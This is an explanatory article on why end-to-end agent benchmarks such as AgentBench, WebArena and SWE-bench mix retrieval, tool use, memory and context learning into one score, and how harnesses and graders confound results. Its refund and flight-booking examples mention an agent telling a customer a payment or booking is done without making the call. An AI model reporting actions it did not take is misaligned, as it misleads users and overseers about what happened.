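# Separating context learning from tool use and retrieval when evaluating language model agents

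## What is being tested when an agent attempts a task?

A language model agent combines a large language model with software that lets it act over several steps, for instance by searching files, running programs or filling in web forms. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for judging each attempt. An agent benchmark typically records one result per task, such as whether the agent fixed the bug or booked the right flight. To succeed, the agent has to find information, operate its tools, remember what it found, understand it and act on it. Researchers have tried in various ways to measure one of these abilities, learning something new from the text at hand, separately from the others.

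### Weights, context and the agent loop

A language model produces text in response to the text it receives, which is called its context. In an agent, the context holds instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's messages, documents and the results of earlier steps. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. The model's output also counts toward that maximum (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

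A model also draws on the many facts that training stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge and contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt. A model can use parametric knowledge to complete "The capital of Hungary is" without consulting a document. But ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so stored facts go out of date. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of football's world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, and a model whose training ended before that match can get the new answer only from its context.

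A model's weights and context can disagree, and it is hard to predict which the model will follow. Fouilhé and colleagues put false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about that capital, and recorded which city each of 31 models favoured. Larger models favoured the memorised answer more on average, though the wording of the question alone could shift a model's preference by tens of percentage points. A fluent passage elaborating the false claim made every model more likely to follow the context. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and a careful reader might well reject a statement so plainly false. Augenstein adds that such open conflicts are rare in the documents that real search systems return. The experiment is still good evidence that a model may answer from its weights even when its context contradicts them.

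On its own, a model returns text and stops. The software that turns it into an agent is the harness, which many papers call a scaffold. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and ends the run. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and Bolin sets out that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

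1. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model requested a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back.
4. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of calls.

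A model has no memory across steps beyond what the harness puts back into its context (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*). Codex, for example, resends the accumulated history with each request.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. A customer writes that headphones delivered 41 days ago have stopped working in one ear and asks for a refund. The headphones cost $80, plus $9 for shipping. The shop's refund policy is an internal document that was not in any model's training data. Under this policy, the shop accepts ordinary returns for 30 days after delivery. For faulty goods, the limit is 60 days and the shop refunds the price of the item but not the shipping, so this customer should get $80.

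The first prompt contains the shop's instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message, but not the policy, so the agent has to search for it. Finding the information a task needs and putting it into the context is called retrieval. The model writes a query, and a search tool returns documents. The query "return window" might bring up the page on ordinary returns but miss the one on faulty goods, and an agent that never sees the 60-day rule will turn the customer away.

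A miss like that is only partly due to the search software. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a test that closely resembles the refund example, simulated customers bring requests to a bank's support agent, which must work from 698 internal documents. With the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 brought 57% of the necessary documents into its context during the run, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off brought in 28%. The difference came from the queries the models wrote and how they followed them up.

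After finding the title of the right document, the agent must open it. This requires tool use, which means choosing a suitable tool, giving it valid inputs and interpreting the output. If the agent gets the document's number wrong, the tool returns an error or, worse, a different policy. The search was also a tool call, and the refund will be another. Shi and colleagues deliberately linked these abilities by mentioning 51 of the bank's tools only in the text of its documents, so an agent that misses the relevant document does not learn that the tool exists.

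As the conversation continues, the customer looks up the order number, asks about another parcel, and then asks about the headphones again. Memory is the ability to keep information available across all these steps, and the harness handles much of this. When the prompt grows too long, Codex and similar agents compact it, replacing the history with a shorter version. A summary might keep "returns accepted for 30 days" but drop the exception for faulty goods, and the model would then reason correctly from the wrong rule. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later. Some agents write notes to a file outside the context and read them back when needed, which protects a detail from a bad summary only if the model wrote it down.

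If the full policy is in the context when the model rules on the case, the model has nothing left to find. It still needs context learning to work out that a silent earpiece is a fault, that 41 days falls within 60, and that the shop keeps the shipping fee. The model might instead apply a 30-day limit, which is common in retail, despite what the text says. It might also get the deadline right but refund the shipping. Shi and colleagues describe a comparable mistake at their bank, whose policy automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a disputed transaction is pending. When a customer asked for both a dispute and a higher limit, many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

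The last step is to issue the refund. This is an action, meaning a step that changes something outside the conversation, in this case a call to the payment tool with the order number and the amount, $80. The model may work out the right amount but enter a different one, or tell the customer that the money is on its way without making the call. Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome. A flight-booking agent can end its transcript by announcing a booking, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

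A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an agent solved a task. A grader that checked only the shop's payment records would fail all of these runs on the same evidence, a missing $80 refund.

### Context learning and two kinds of test

Context learning means that a model acquires new knowledge from its context and applies it correctly to a task. Repeating the 60-day rule word for word does not count as context learning, and neither does a correct ruling that the model could have reached from its training alone. The model's weights do not change, so a later conversation starts without the knowledge unless someone supplies it again.

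*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes context learning from in-context learning, an older and more widely used term that mostly refers to picking up the form of a task from a few worked examples. Context learning requires the knowledge to be new, which a tester can check with a no-context control, asking the same questions with the context removed. When Shi and colleagues removed the document collection, average success across models fell to about 2%, so the models evidently did not have the bank's rules in their weights. Some of the remaining success came from two tasks that only check whether the agent refrains from inventing an answer.

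An end-to-end benchmark scores only the final outcome of an agent's run. AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench and the standard form of the bank test all work this way. A one-shot test gives the model all the context it needs and has it answer once, without tools. For the refund, a tester would paste the policy and the customer's case into a single prompt and ask what the shop owes. A good answer would not show whether the model could have found the policy or issued the payment. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, describes this setup as simulating the final step of an agent's problem solving. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in agents, similarly distinguish tests of individual abilities from benchmarks of end-to-end behaviour.

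Deciding which context is needed takes some judgement. Shi and colleagues also tried putting the bank's entire collection, about 195,000 tokens, into the prompt. The best models completed only about 12% of tasks, less than half the share GPT-5.2 completed when it searched the files itself. A tester who supplies only the relevant pages has therefore already done a valuable part of the agent's job.

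Here, "one-shot" means that the model gives one answer, and the prompt need not contain any demonstrations. The term also has an older meaning that is still in use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used it for a prompt containing one demonstration, such as an English word and its French translation placed before the word to translate. In that paper, zero-shot prompts had no demonstrations, and few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100.

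### Why the difference matters

A developer whose agent mishandles refunds has to decide what to fix. If the agent never finds the page on faulty goods, the developer may need a better search tool, clearer document titles or a model that writes better queries. None of these will help if the page was in the context and the model misapplied it.

In the bank test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost the same share of tasks, 25.5% and 24.7%, when each used the search method that suited it best. When Shi and colleagues placed the required documents directly in the context, GPT-5.2 rose to 32.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.7%. The test has only 97 tasks, so the figures are rough, but difficulties with search seem to have lowered Claude's score by about twice as many points as GPT-5.2's, which could not be seen from their nearly equal scores. Both models still failed most tasks with the right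 documents in context, partly because they misread policies. The agents also had to question the customer and make the correct tool calls, so the remaining failures cannot all be attributed to poor context learning.

Someone choosing between models from a leaderboard has less information. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent testing firm's ranking that uses the same banking test, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The best score has roughly doubled since the original results in March. The ranking does not show whether the newer models search better, read policies better or make fewer mistakes with the tools.

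A score of this kind also depends on more than the model. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same number as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a measure of the agent that someone would deploy, and argue that only the last reading is well defined. A company that runs the top model in its own harness, with its own search system, is deploying a different agent from the one on the leaderboard.

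## How do AgentBench, WebArena and SWE-bench join several abilities in one score?

The bank test follows the pattern of older benchmarks. AgentBench, WebArena and SWE-bench all appeared in 2023, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) counts them among the most widely cited tests of agents. All three score agents end to end, but they require different mixes of abilities because their designers made different choices about what to put in the prompt and what to leave for the agent to find.

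### AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,091 test tasks in eight environments. The household, shopping and browsing tasks come from existing benchmarks, and the others were assembled from a variety of material. For example, people wrote or collected about half of the operating system tasks, starting from Stack Overflow questions, and GPT-4 generated most of the rest.

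| Environment | Test tasks | What the agent can do | What the grader measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 144 | Run commands in a Linux terminal | Whether the answer or the final state of the system is correct |
| Database | 300 | Run queries in SQL, a database language | Whether the answer or the altered table is correct |
| Knowledge graph | 150 | Call seven query tools on Freebase, a store of linked facts | Overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones |
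| Card game | 20 | Choose a card, a move and a target | Win rate (70%) and damage to the opponent (30%) |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 50 | Ask yes-or-no questions about a strange story | Share of the plot's key points that the agent guessed |
| Household | 50 | Pick from a list of actions in a simulated home | Whether the agent reached the goal |
| Web shopping | 200 | Search and click in a simulated shop | How closely the purchase matches the request, from 0 to 1 |
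| Web browsing | 177 | Pick part of a page, then click, type or select | Share of steps that match a human demonstration |

Only three of the eight measures are a plain pass or fail for the whole task. The others give partial credit.

The first prompt contains the instructions and the permitted actions, and usually a worked example. At each turn the model writes a short line of reasoning and one action, and the harness returns the result. When the history exceeds roughly 3,500 tokens, the harness keeps the original instructions and the latest exchanges and replaces the rest with a notice.

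An AgentBench run ends when the agent submits an answer, reaches the goal or runs out of turns. The limit is 8 rounds for the operating system tasks and 15 actions for the knowledge graph tasks. A badly formatted reply can also end a run early. In the database tasks, one is enough, and in the card game an agent loses if it fails five times to produce a legal move. Liu and colleagues sorted the runs by how they ended, but a format failure still lowers the same score as a wrong answer.

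The environments differ most in how much the agent has to find. The card game, Aquawar, comes from a 2021 student competition at Tsinghua University. Each player commands four fish with special abilities, and the prompt gives the rules and describes the fish on both sides. As in the refund case with the policy already in the context, the agent has nothing to look up, although the opponent's fish start out hidden and it has to work out which is which. These rules probably appear rarely in most models' training data, so the game comes fairly close to a test of context learning. However, winning also takes strategy, and Liu and colleagues did not run a no-context control.

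The knowledge graph task is at the other extreme. Freebase holds more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, far too many for a prompt, and AgentBench kept only questions that need at least five tool calls. To name the designer of a certain kind of rocket engine, an agent has to look up which relations exist, follow two of them to two sets of engines, intersect the sets and then follow another relation to the designer. The browsing tasks fall somewhere between. A small separate model does some of the retrieval by ranking the parts of each web page, and the agent then chooses from a handful of candidates.

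Liu and colleagues combined the eight results by dividing a model's score in each environment by the average score of the 27 models they tested, then taking the mean of the eight ratios. A model with average results everywhere would get 1. GPT-4 scored 78.0 in the household tasks, where the average was 13.0, which gives a ratio of 6. In shopping it scored 61.1 against an average of 30.7, a ratio of 2. GPT-4 scored 4.01 overall, Claude 2 came next with 2.49, and the best open model, CodeLlama 34B, scored 0.96. These results date from 2023, and developers have since replaced the models.

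The separate environment scores give more information than the total. A model that does well in the card game and badly on the knowledge graph might have trouble with retrieval, but this would be a guess, because the two environments also differ in difficulty, reply format, number of turns and the measure used for scoring.

### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides four kinds of working website: an online shop with about 90,000 products, a forum modelled on Reddit, a GitLab site where programmers share code, and a shop's administration pages. It also includes a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, an offline copy of Wikipedia and some user manuals. All of these run on the tester's own computers, so the content doesn't change between tests, and the tester can restore the sites after an agent alters them. The agent starts logged in as a particular user, such as a customer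 with more than 35 past orders.

WebArena has 812 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues produced from 241 templates. Some ask for information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. Others require the agent to reach a certain page or change something, for instance by publishing a post or deleting reviews. A few are impossible, and the correct response is to say so.

At each step the agent sees the address and content of the current page and a list of open tabs. The original experiments presented the content as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that numbers its links, buttons and fields. The agent can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, go to an address, or stop and give an answer. The original harness also ended a run after 30 steps, after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent kept repeating one action on an unchanged page.

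For a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the agent's answer must match the reference exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning according to GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's judgments by hand and agreed with 39. For a task that changes something on the site, a program fetches the relevant content, such as the newest forum post, and checks that it has the required properties.

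One task asks for an efficient route around Pittsburgh's art museums, which the agent must record in the README, or introductory file, of a code repository. It involves roughly these steps:

1. The agent finds out which art museums Pittsburgh has. Choosing Wikipedia and the right article is retrieval, and typing the search and following links is tool use. A model might also remember some of the museums from its training.
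2. It looks up each museum on the map. This needs memory, because the Wikipedia article is no longer on the screen. The original agents received only the task, the current page, the list of tabs and their own last action, so they would have had to return to the Wikipedia tab or write the names down somewhere.
3. It puts the museums in a sensible order. The model has to reason about distances it has just read, but there is no new rule or procedure to learn, so the demand on context learning is modest.
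4. It finds the right repository, which is retrieval again, then opens the README for editing and saves the route. The saved change is the action. The grader inspects the content of the repository and ignores the museum search.

Context learning matters more when a page contains something that looks like the answer. In another task, the agent has to find the best-selling product of 2022 in the shop's administration pages. The home page lists best sellers based on recent purchases, so the agent has to generate a separate report for the 2022 figures. Zhou and colleagues describe a GPT-4 agent that answered from the home page. The agent stopped searching because it misjudged what it had already read, though one could also call this a retrieval failure, since the right figures never entered the context.

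The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the WebArena tasks. Adding one sentence to its prompt, an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, lowered this to 11.70%, because the agent gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) gives 10.59% for the best GPT-4 agent, presumably from an earlier version of the WebArena paper. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks.

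Albayaydh and colleagues report that an agent with a specialised harness for business use scored 61.7% in 2025. Both the model and the harness had changed since 2023, so the difference between 14% and 62% does not measure the improvement in models alone.

### SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, all the material is available to the agent from the start, whereas a web agent discovers its material page by page. The tasks come from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Each project has a repository containing its files and their history. Users report bugs or request features in "issues", and programmers propose changes in "pull requests".

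Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the project had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded any case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

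The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. An issue has 195 words on average, and a repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The programmers' own fixes changed 33 lines on average, usually in one or two files. A model can therefore have access to the whole repository without having the relevant part in its context. Claude 2, which had the longest context window among the commercial models in the first experiments, could take 100,000 tokens, a small fraction of a typical repository.

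The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group failed before the programmers' fix and passed after it, and shows whether the patch resolves the issue. The second group passed both before and after the fix, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else. The median task has 51 tests in the second group. The patch must pass every test in both groups, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one existing function counts as a failure.

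SWE-bench does not prescribe which tools to use or when a run ends. The first experiments used no agent. A keyword search, BM25, picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch in a single response. This was close to a one-shot test, except that the search often missed the files that needed changing. Later harnesses let the model search the repository itself, open files, run code and correct its mistakes over many steps.

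One task concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from comments in source code. A user reported that Sphinx did not format a section called "Other Parameters" properly when a particular setting was on. The report included the code that the user suspected and examples that reproduced the error.

An agent has to find this code in the Sphinx repository, which typically has about 1,500 files. The retrieval is easy because a text search for a line from the issue should lead to the right file. Running the search and opening the file require tool use. The agent must then work out a correct fix. A similar function in the same file, which formats ordinary parameters, first checks whether the setting is on, and the fix has to do the same. This step most resembles context learning, since the model has to learn how this program treats the setting and apply that to a new case. If the agent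 goes on to read other files or run tests, it also has to remember what it learned until it writes the patch. The patch is the action, and it must be in a valid format.

Jimenez and colleagues examined an attempt at this task by SWE-Llama, a model they had trained to write such patches, with the right file already in the prompt. SWE-Llama edited the right function but wrote it as if the setting were always on, so the patch failed a hidden test that switched the setting off. Retrieval cannot explain this failure, because the function SWE-Llama should have imitated was already in the context. An ordinary SWE-bench result would look the same if the agent had never found the file. A success would also be ambiguous, because Sphinx is public and a model may have seen its code, or even the fix, during training.

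The best model in the first experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 tasks selected after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. Most scores published since then are for this version. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI does not name the harness used for either score. It has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results because some tests are still faulty and there are signs that models had seen solutions in training.

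To compare models, the maintainers of SWE-bench also run them all in one simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, which works through a command line. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 first there, with 76.8%. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that OpenHands, a more elaborate harness, reached 77.6% with models that score several points lower in mini-SWE-agent. These figures are not comparable with Claude 2's original 1.96%, because they come from a smaller and cleaner set of tasks and from agents that could explore the repository. Claude 2 had only one response and the files picked by a keyword search.

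### Why the designers scored whole tasks

The designers had good reasons to grade outcomes, starting with realism. Earlier coding tests mostly used self-contained problems with solutions of a few lines, whereas a programmer has to find the fault in a large project before fixing it. Jimenez and colleagues argue that a task that tests only one or two skills tends to be too simple, gives the model a reduced role, and may reveal little about how to improve it. Liu and colleagues similarly wanted to test the complete process of working with a database, because previous research had concentrated on single steps, such as translating a question into SQL.

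Outcomes are also easier to judge objectively than intermediate steps. A program can check whether a post exists or the tests pass, and every agent faces the same check. To judge the steps, someone would have to decide which searches were sensible and which notes were worth keeping.

The argument from freedom seems to me the strongest of the three, and it applies most clearly to the web.

Two agents can reach the same result by different routes, and Zhou and colleagues argue that comparing an agent's actions with a reference sequence penalises valid alternatives. In AgentBench's browsing tasks, for example, an agent that took another workable route would lose credit because Liu and colleagues scored each step against a human demonstration. They did so because even the best models completed only a single-digit percentage of those tasks in full. SWE-bench instead accepts any patch that passes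 the tests, whether it comes from a keyword search and one response or from an agent that worked for hours. But the tests come from one programmer's solution, and Gorinova and colleagues argue that they can reject equally valid designs.

The same freedom makes it hard to say which abilities a task requires, because an agent can often replace one with another. It can reopen a page it has forgotten, or recall a fact from training that it failed to find. The table therefore lists the abilities each benchmark typically requires, judged from its design and the harnesses used in the first experiments.

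| Ability | AgentBench | WebArena | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Heavy in the knowledge graph, slight in the card game | Heavy: the agent must discover the right pages, sometimes across several sites | Substantial: all the files are available, but only a few matter |
| Tool use | Different actions and reply formats in each environment | Browser actions, one at a time | None in the first experiments beyond a valid patch; later agents search, edit and run code |
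| Memory | Matters in long runs, where the harness drops older messages | Matters whenever a task spans several pages; the first agents saw only the current page and their last action | Slight with a single response; greater for agents that read many files, though they can reopen them |
| Context learning | Clearest in the card game, which has its rules in the prompt | Usually modest: reading facts and understanding what a page shows | Often important: how the project's code works, unless the model knows it from training |
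| Action | Changes to files or tables in some tasks, moves in games, answers in others | Posts, edits and settings in some tasks, answers in others | A patch that must pass all the hidden tests |

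## Why can a score alone not show which ability failed?

The refund agent succeeds only if it finds the policy, applies it correctly to the headphones and sends the customer $80. Its solve rate, the share of tasks it completes, therefore depends on several abilities. Dou and colleagues complain that benchmarks in which models gather their own information rarely distinguish a retrieval error from a failure to learn from context. The solve rate alone cannot make that distinction, however many tasks a benchmark contains.

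### Two agents with the same score

Suppose that an agent finds the information it needs in a share R of its runs. In a share L of those runs it learns the right thing from that information, and in a share A of the runs that get this far it acts correctly. If success requires all three, then:

solve rate = R × L × A

Tool use and memory would add more factors, but three are enough to show the problem with two imaginary agents.

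| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (R) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Context learning (L) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Action (A) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Solve rate | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Solve rate with perfect retrieval | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Solve rate with perfect context learning | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Solve rate with perfect action | 0.45 | 0.45 |

These agents would tie on a leaderboard, but their developers need to improve different abilities. Perfect retrieval would raise agent A's score by only 4 points, because A would still misapply half of what it found, but it would double agent B's score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practice, finds something similar in real systems, where improving one part often fails to improve the final results.

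Running more tasks would measure the 36% score more precisely, but it would not show which stage failed, because the score is the product of three unknown success rates and many combinations give the same product. The score does set a lower limit on each rate, since no stage can succeed less often than the whole task. If an agent completes 95% of its tasks, each stage must succeed at least 95% of the time, so the ambiguity matters much less at high scores.

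An agent could also score about 36% even if none of its abilities is weak. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the probability that an agent completes a task with N independent steps as (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the chance that each step fails. With 100 steps and a 1% chance of failure at each, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time. The agent's developer would do better to shorten the task or add checks than to search for a single faulty stage.

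Adding up results from different kinds of tasks makes it even harder to tell which ability failed. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves that when a benchmark draws on more than one ability, two models can get the same total with different strengths. In AgentBench, for example, one model might match another's total by doing better in the card game and worse on the knowledge graph.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real agent that resembled agent B. Shao and colleagues designed a computer security task to test whether an agent could retain and reuse information. The agent had to discover a value, complete several other steps and then use the value again. Running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small Google model, the agent completed 5 of 15 runs, which looks like poor reuse. But it had discovered the value in only 6 runs, and it completed 5 of those.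 Fifteen runs are few, but in a larger set without any added help, the agent completed 63 of the 65 runs in which it had found the value. Its weakness was discovery, which the task was not designed to test. Shao and colleagues could tell only because they had recorded which steps each run reached.

### Where the multiplication breaks down

The formula is exact as long as each rate is calculated only from runs that passed the earlier stages. Multiplying results from separate tests of each ability is less reliable, because the stages are often not independent and success often does not require all of them.

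Some tasks are harder than others at every stage. Suppose retrieval and context learning each succeed 90% of the time on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and that half the tasks are easy. The agent then passes both stages on 81% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. Multiplying the two abilities' average success rates, which are both 60%, would give only 36%.

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 57 tasks in which an agent must write a program that reconstructs an image from scientific measurements, such as the raw data of an MRI scan. The paper also tests planning and function writing separately. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a correct plan for 29 tasks. When it was given the correct plan and asked to write the individual functions, every function passed for 13 tasks. Multiplying these rates predicts that the agent would complete about 12% of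 the full tasks, but it completed 17, or 30%.

| Result of the separate tests | Tasks | Completed end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and functions correct | 7 | 5 |
| Only the plan correct | 22 | 8 |
| Only the functions correct | 6 | 1 |
| Neither correct | 22 | 3 |

About seven tasks would have both a correct plan and correct functions by chance alone, so shared difficulty does not explain the gap. Most of the extra successes were on tasks where the model had failed at least one of the separate tests. In the full task, the agent could revise its program up to five times after seeing the errors. The final grading was also less strict, since any image close enough to the reference in quality passed, while many function tests required a near-exact numerical match. In one task, the model planned to treat a changing image of a black hole as almost static, which was wrong in principle, but the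 result passed because the image changed so slowly.

In the first row of the table, the model failed two tasks even though it had passed both separate tests. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to integration, meaning that the agent did not keep names and data formats consistent across a program's files. Neither test covered that ability, so a developer could improve the agent on everything the tests measured without fixing the cause of these failures.

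Retries can raise a score without improving the underlying ability. If agent B notices each failed search and gets one more independent try, its retrieval rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and its solve rate from 0.36 to 0.54. Knowledge from training can also raise the score. If B instead answers 40% of the questions from memory when its search fails, its solve rate is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) × 0.8, or 0.52.

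Errors can also spread from one stage to the next. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked, wrote the whole site in the wrong folder, and discovered the problem only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. The save failed because of the earlier error, not because the agent lacked the ability to save files.

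Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using seven models from 2025. In the median run, which lasted 27 steps, the decisive error came at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports similar timing in 47 failed runs, with the decisive step a median of 28% of the way through. But agents can recover from early errors, and did so at least once in 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied.

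A model can also make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Asking the model to check its work did not fully fix this. Showing it only the most recent turns helped a good deal, but this works only for tasks that don't require the older ones. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning also occurs in larger models but disappears when a model reasons before answering. It may therefore matter less for today's reasoning models than for older models.

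The simple product therefore predicts scores poorly. The retries, remembered facts and spreading errors that make it fail also make a score harder to interpret, because they add unknowns to the three in the formula.

### The model, the harness and the grader

A score also depends on the agent's harness, which may exercise some of these abilities on the model's behalf, and on the grader, which may not measure the result properly. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the harness and j the grader. A leaderboard usually fixes one harness and one grader and varies the model, so readers may attribute differences in score to the models alone.

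According to Zhang and colleagues, this reading fails completely when the harness makes every decision that matters and the grader checks only the form of the submission and what the agent reports about it. Any two models that fill in the harness's template equally well then get the same score, and readers cannot learn a property of either model from the leaderboard. In the opposite case, the model makes all those decisions, and the grader always gives better work a higher score. If two models then face identical versions of a task, a difference in their scores reflects a difference in their behaviour.

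A benchmark can therefore measure a model's decisions only if the harness leaves those decisions to the model, and a tester can check whether it does. If the refund shop's harness automatically inserted the right policy page into every prompt, the score would not measure the model's retrieval. The tester could either let the model search or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

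An evaluation can measure how well models make a decision only if it leaves the decision to them, they choose differently, and the choice affects the result. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues let models decide whether to retry or skip a page after an error. No model skipped in any of 120 runs, so the experiment could not measure how well they made that choice, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped.

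Even when the condition is met and we know whose behaviour a score reflects, a model that searches badly can get the same score as one that reads badly.

Zhang and colleagues developed this argument from a problem with their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. Agents must collect trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes returns errors, duplicate records or misleading summary rows. They must retry failed requests, fetch every page, remove the duplicates and summaries, and submit the cleaned records with a report on their work. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5, while a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

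The script came so close because the original harness retried requests, moved through the pages, cleaned the records and submitted them, which left the model with almost nothing to decide. Separately, the grader never checked the submitted records against the true ones. One of its checks, for example, compared the number of records with the number stated in the agent's own report. Zhang and colleagues submitted a set of invented records, and it scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. An empty submission with a tidy report scored 0.648.

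They then changed the harness and the grader, separately and together. The new harness left the decisions to the model. The new grader compared the submission with the true records and gave an F1 score, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records that the agent found. Seven models attempted one task five times in each harness, and both graders scored every run.

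| | Original grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | All seven models: 0.987 | All seven models: 1.000 |
| New harness | From 0.000 to 0.948 | From 0.000 to 1.000 |

With the original harness, all the models submitted identical records, so a better grader alone could not have separated them. Fixing only the harness made the records differ, but the original grader scored them incorrectly. It gave GPT-5 0.768 for perfect records and Llama 3.3 70B 0.523 for submissions with no correct records. Only fixing both the harness and the grader revealed the true differences: four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored zero.

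Even these repaired scores do not identify the ability that failed. GPT-4o scored 0.400 on a task meant to test whether models could remove duplicates, but its failed runs never reached that step. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 of its runs, of which 14 succeeded. In every run, GPT-4o began by requesting page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. In the successful runs it eventually tried page 1, and then removed the duplicates perfectly. In the others it had trouble recovering from the tool error, and repeated the same request until it gave up and submitted nothing. Llama scored zero for a different reason. It could fetch most of the records when the harness wrote up the results, but submitted an empty set when it had to write them up itself.

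ComtradeBench is an extreme case, and its makers were auditing their own work on a narrow kind of task. They surveyed the graders of nine benchmarks, and only ComtradeBench's judged form and self-reports alone. They classed SWE-bench, WebArena and most of AgentBench as checking real outcomes, though they read the grading code for these three without running it. The harness problem is more widespread, since changing only the harness can noticeably alter a model's score on other benchmarks too.

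### Failures the agent did not cause

A grader that checks real outcomes can still reject good work, as SWE-bench's hidden tests do when they fit only one programmer's solution. OpenAI examined how often this happens in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

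Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, requiring details that the task description did not. In one, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for things that were not in the description. One such task came from a code change that fixed three problems, but the description mentioned only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

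The 59.4% applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI picked because they were difficult for its model. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best agents were failing only about 19% of tasks, so faulty tests could account for a large part of the remaining failures. A developer who treated every failure as a weakness of the agent would waste a good deal of effort.

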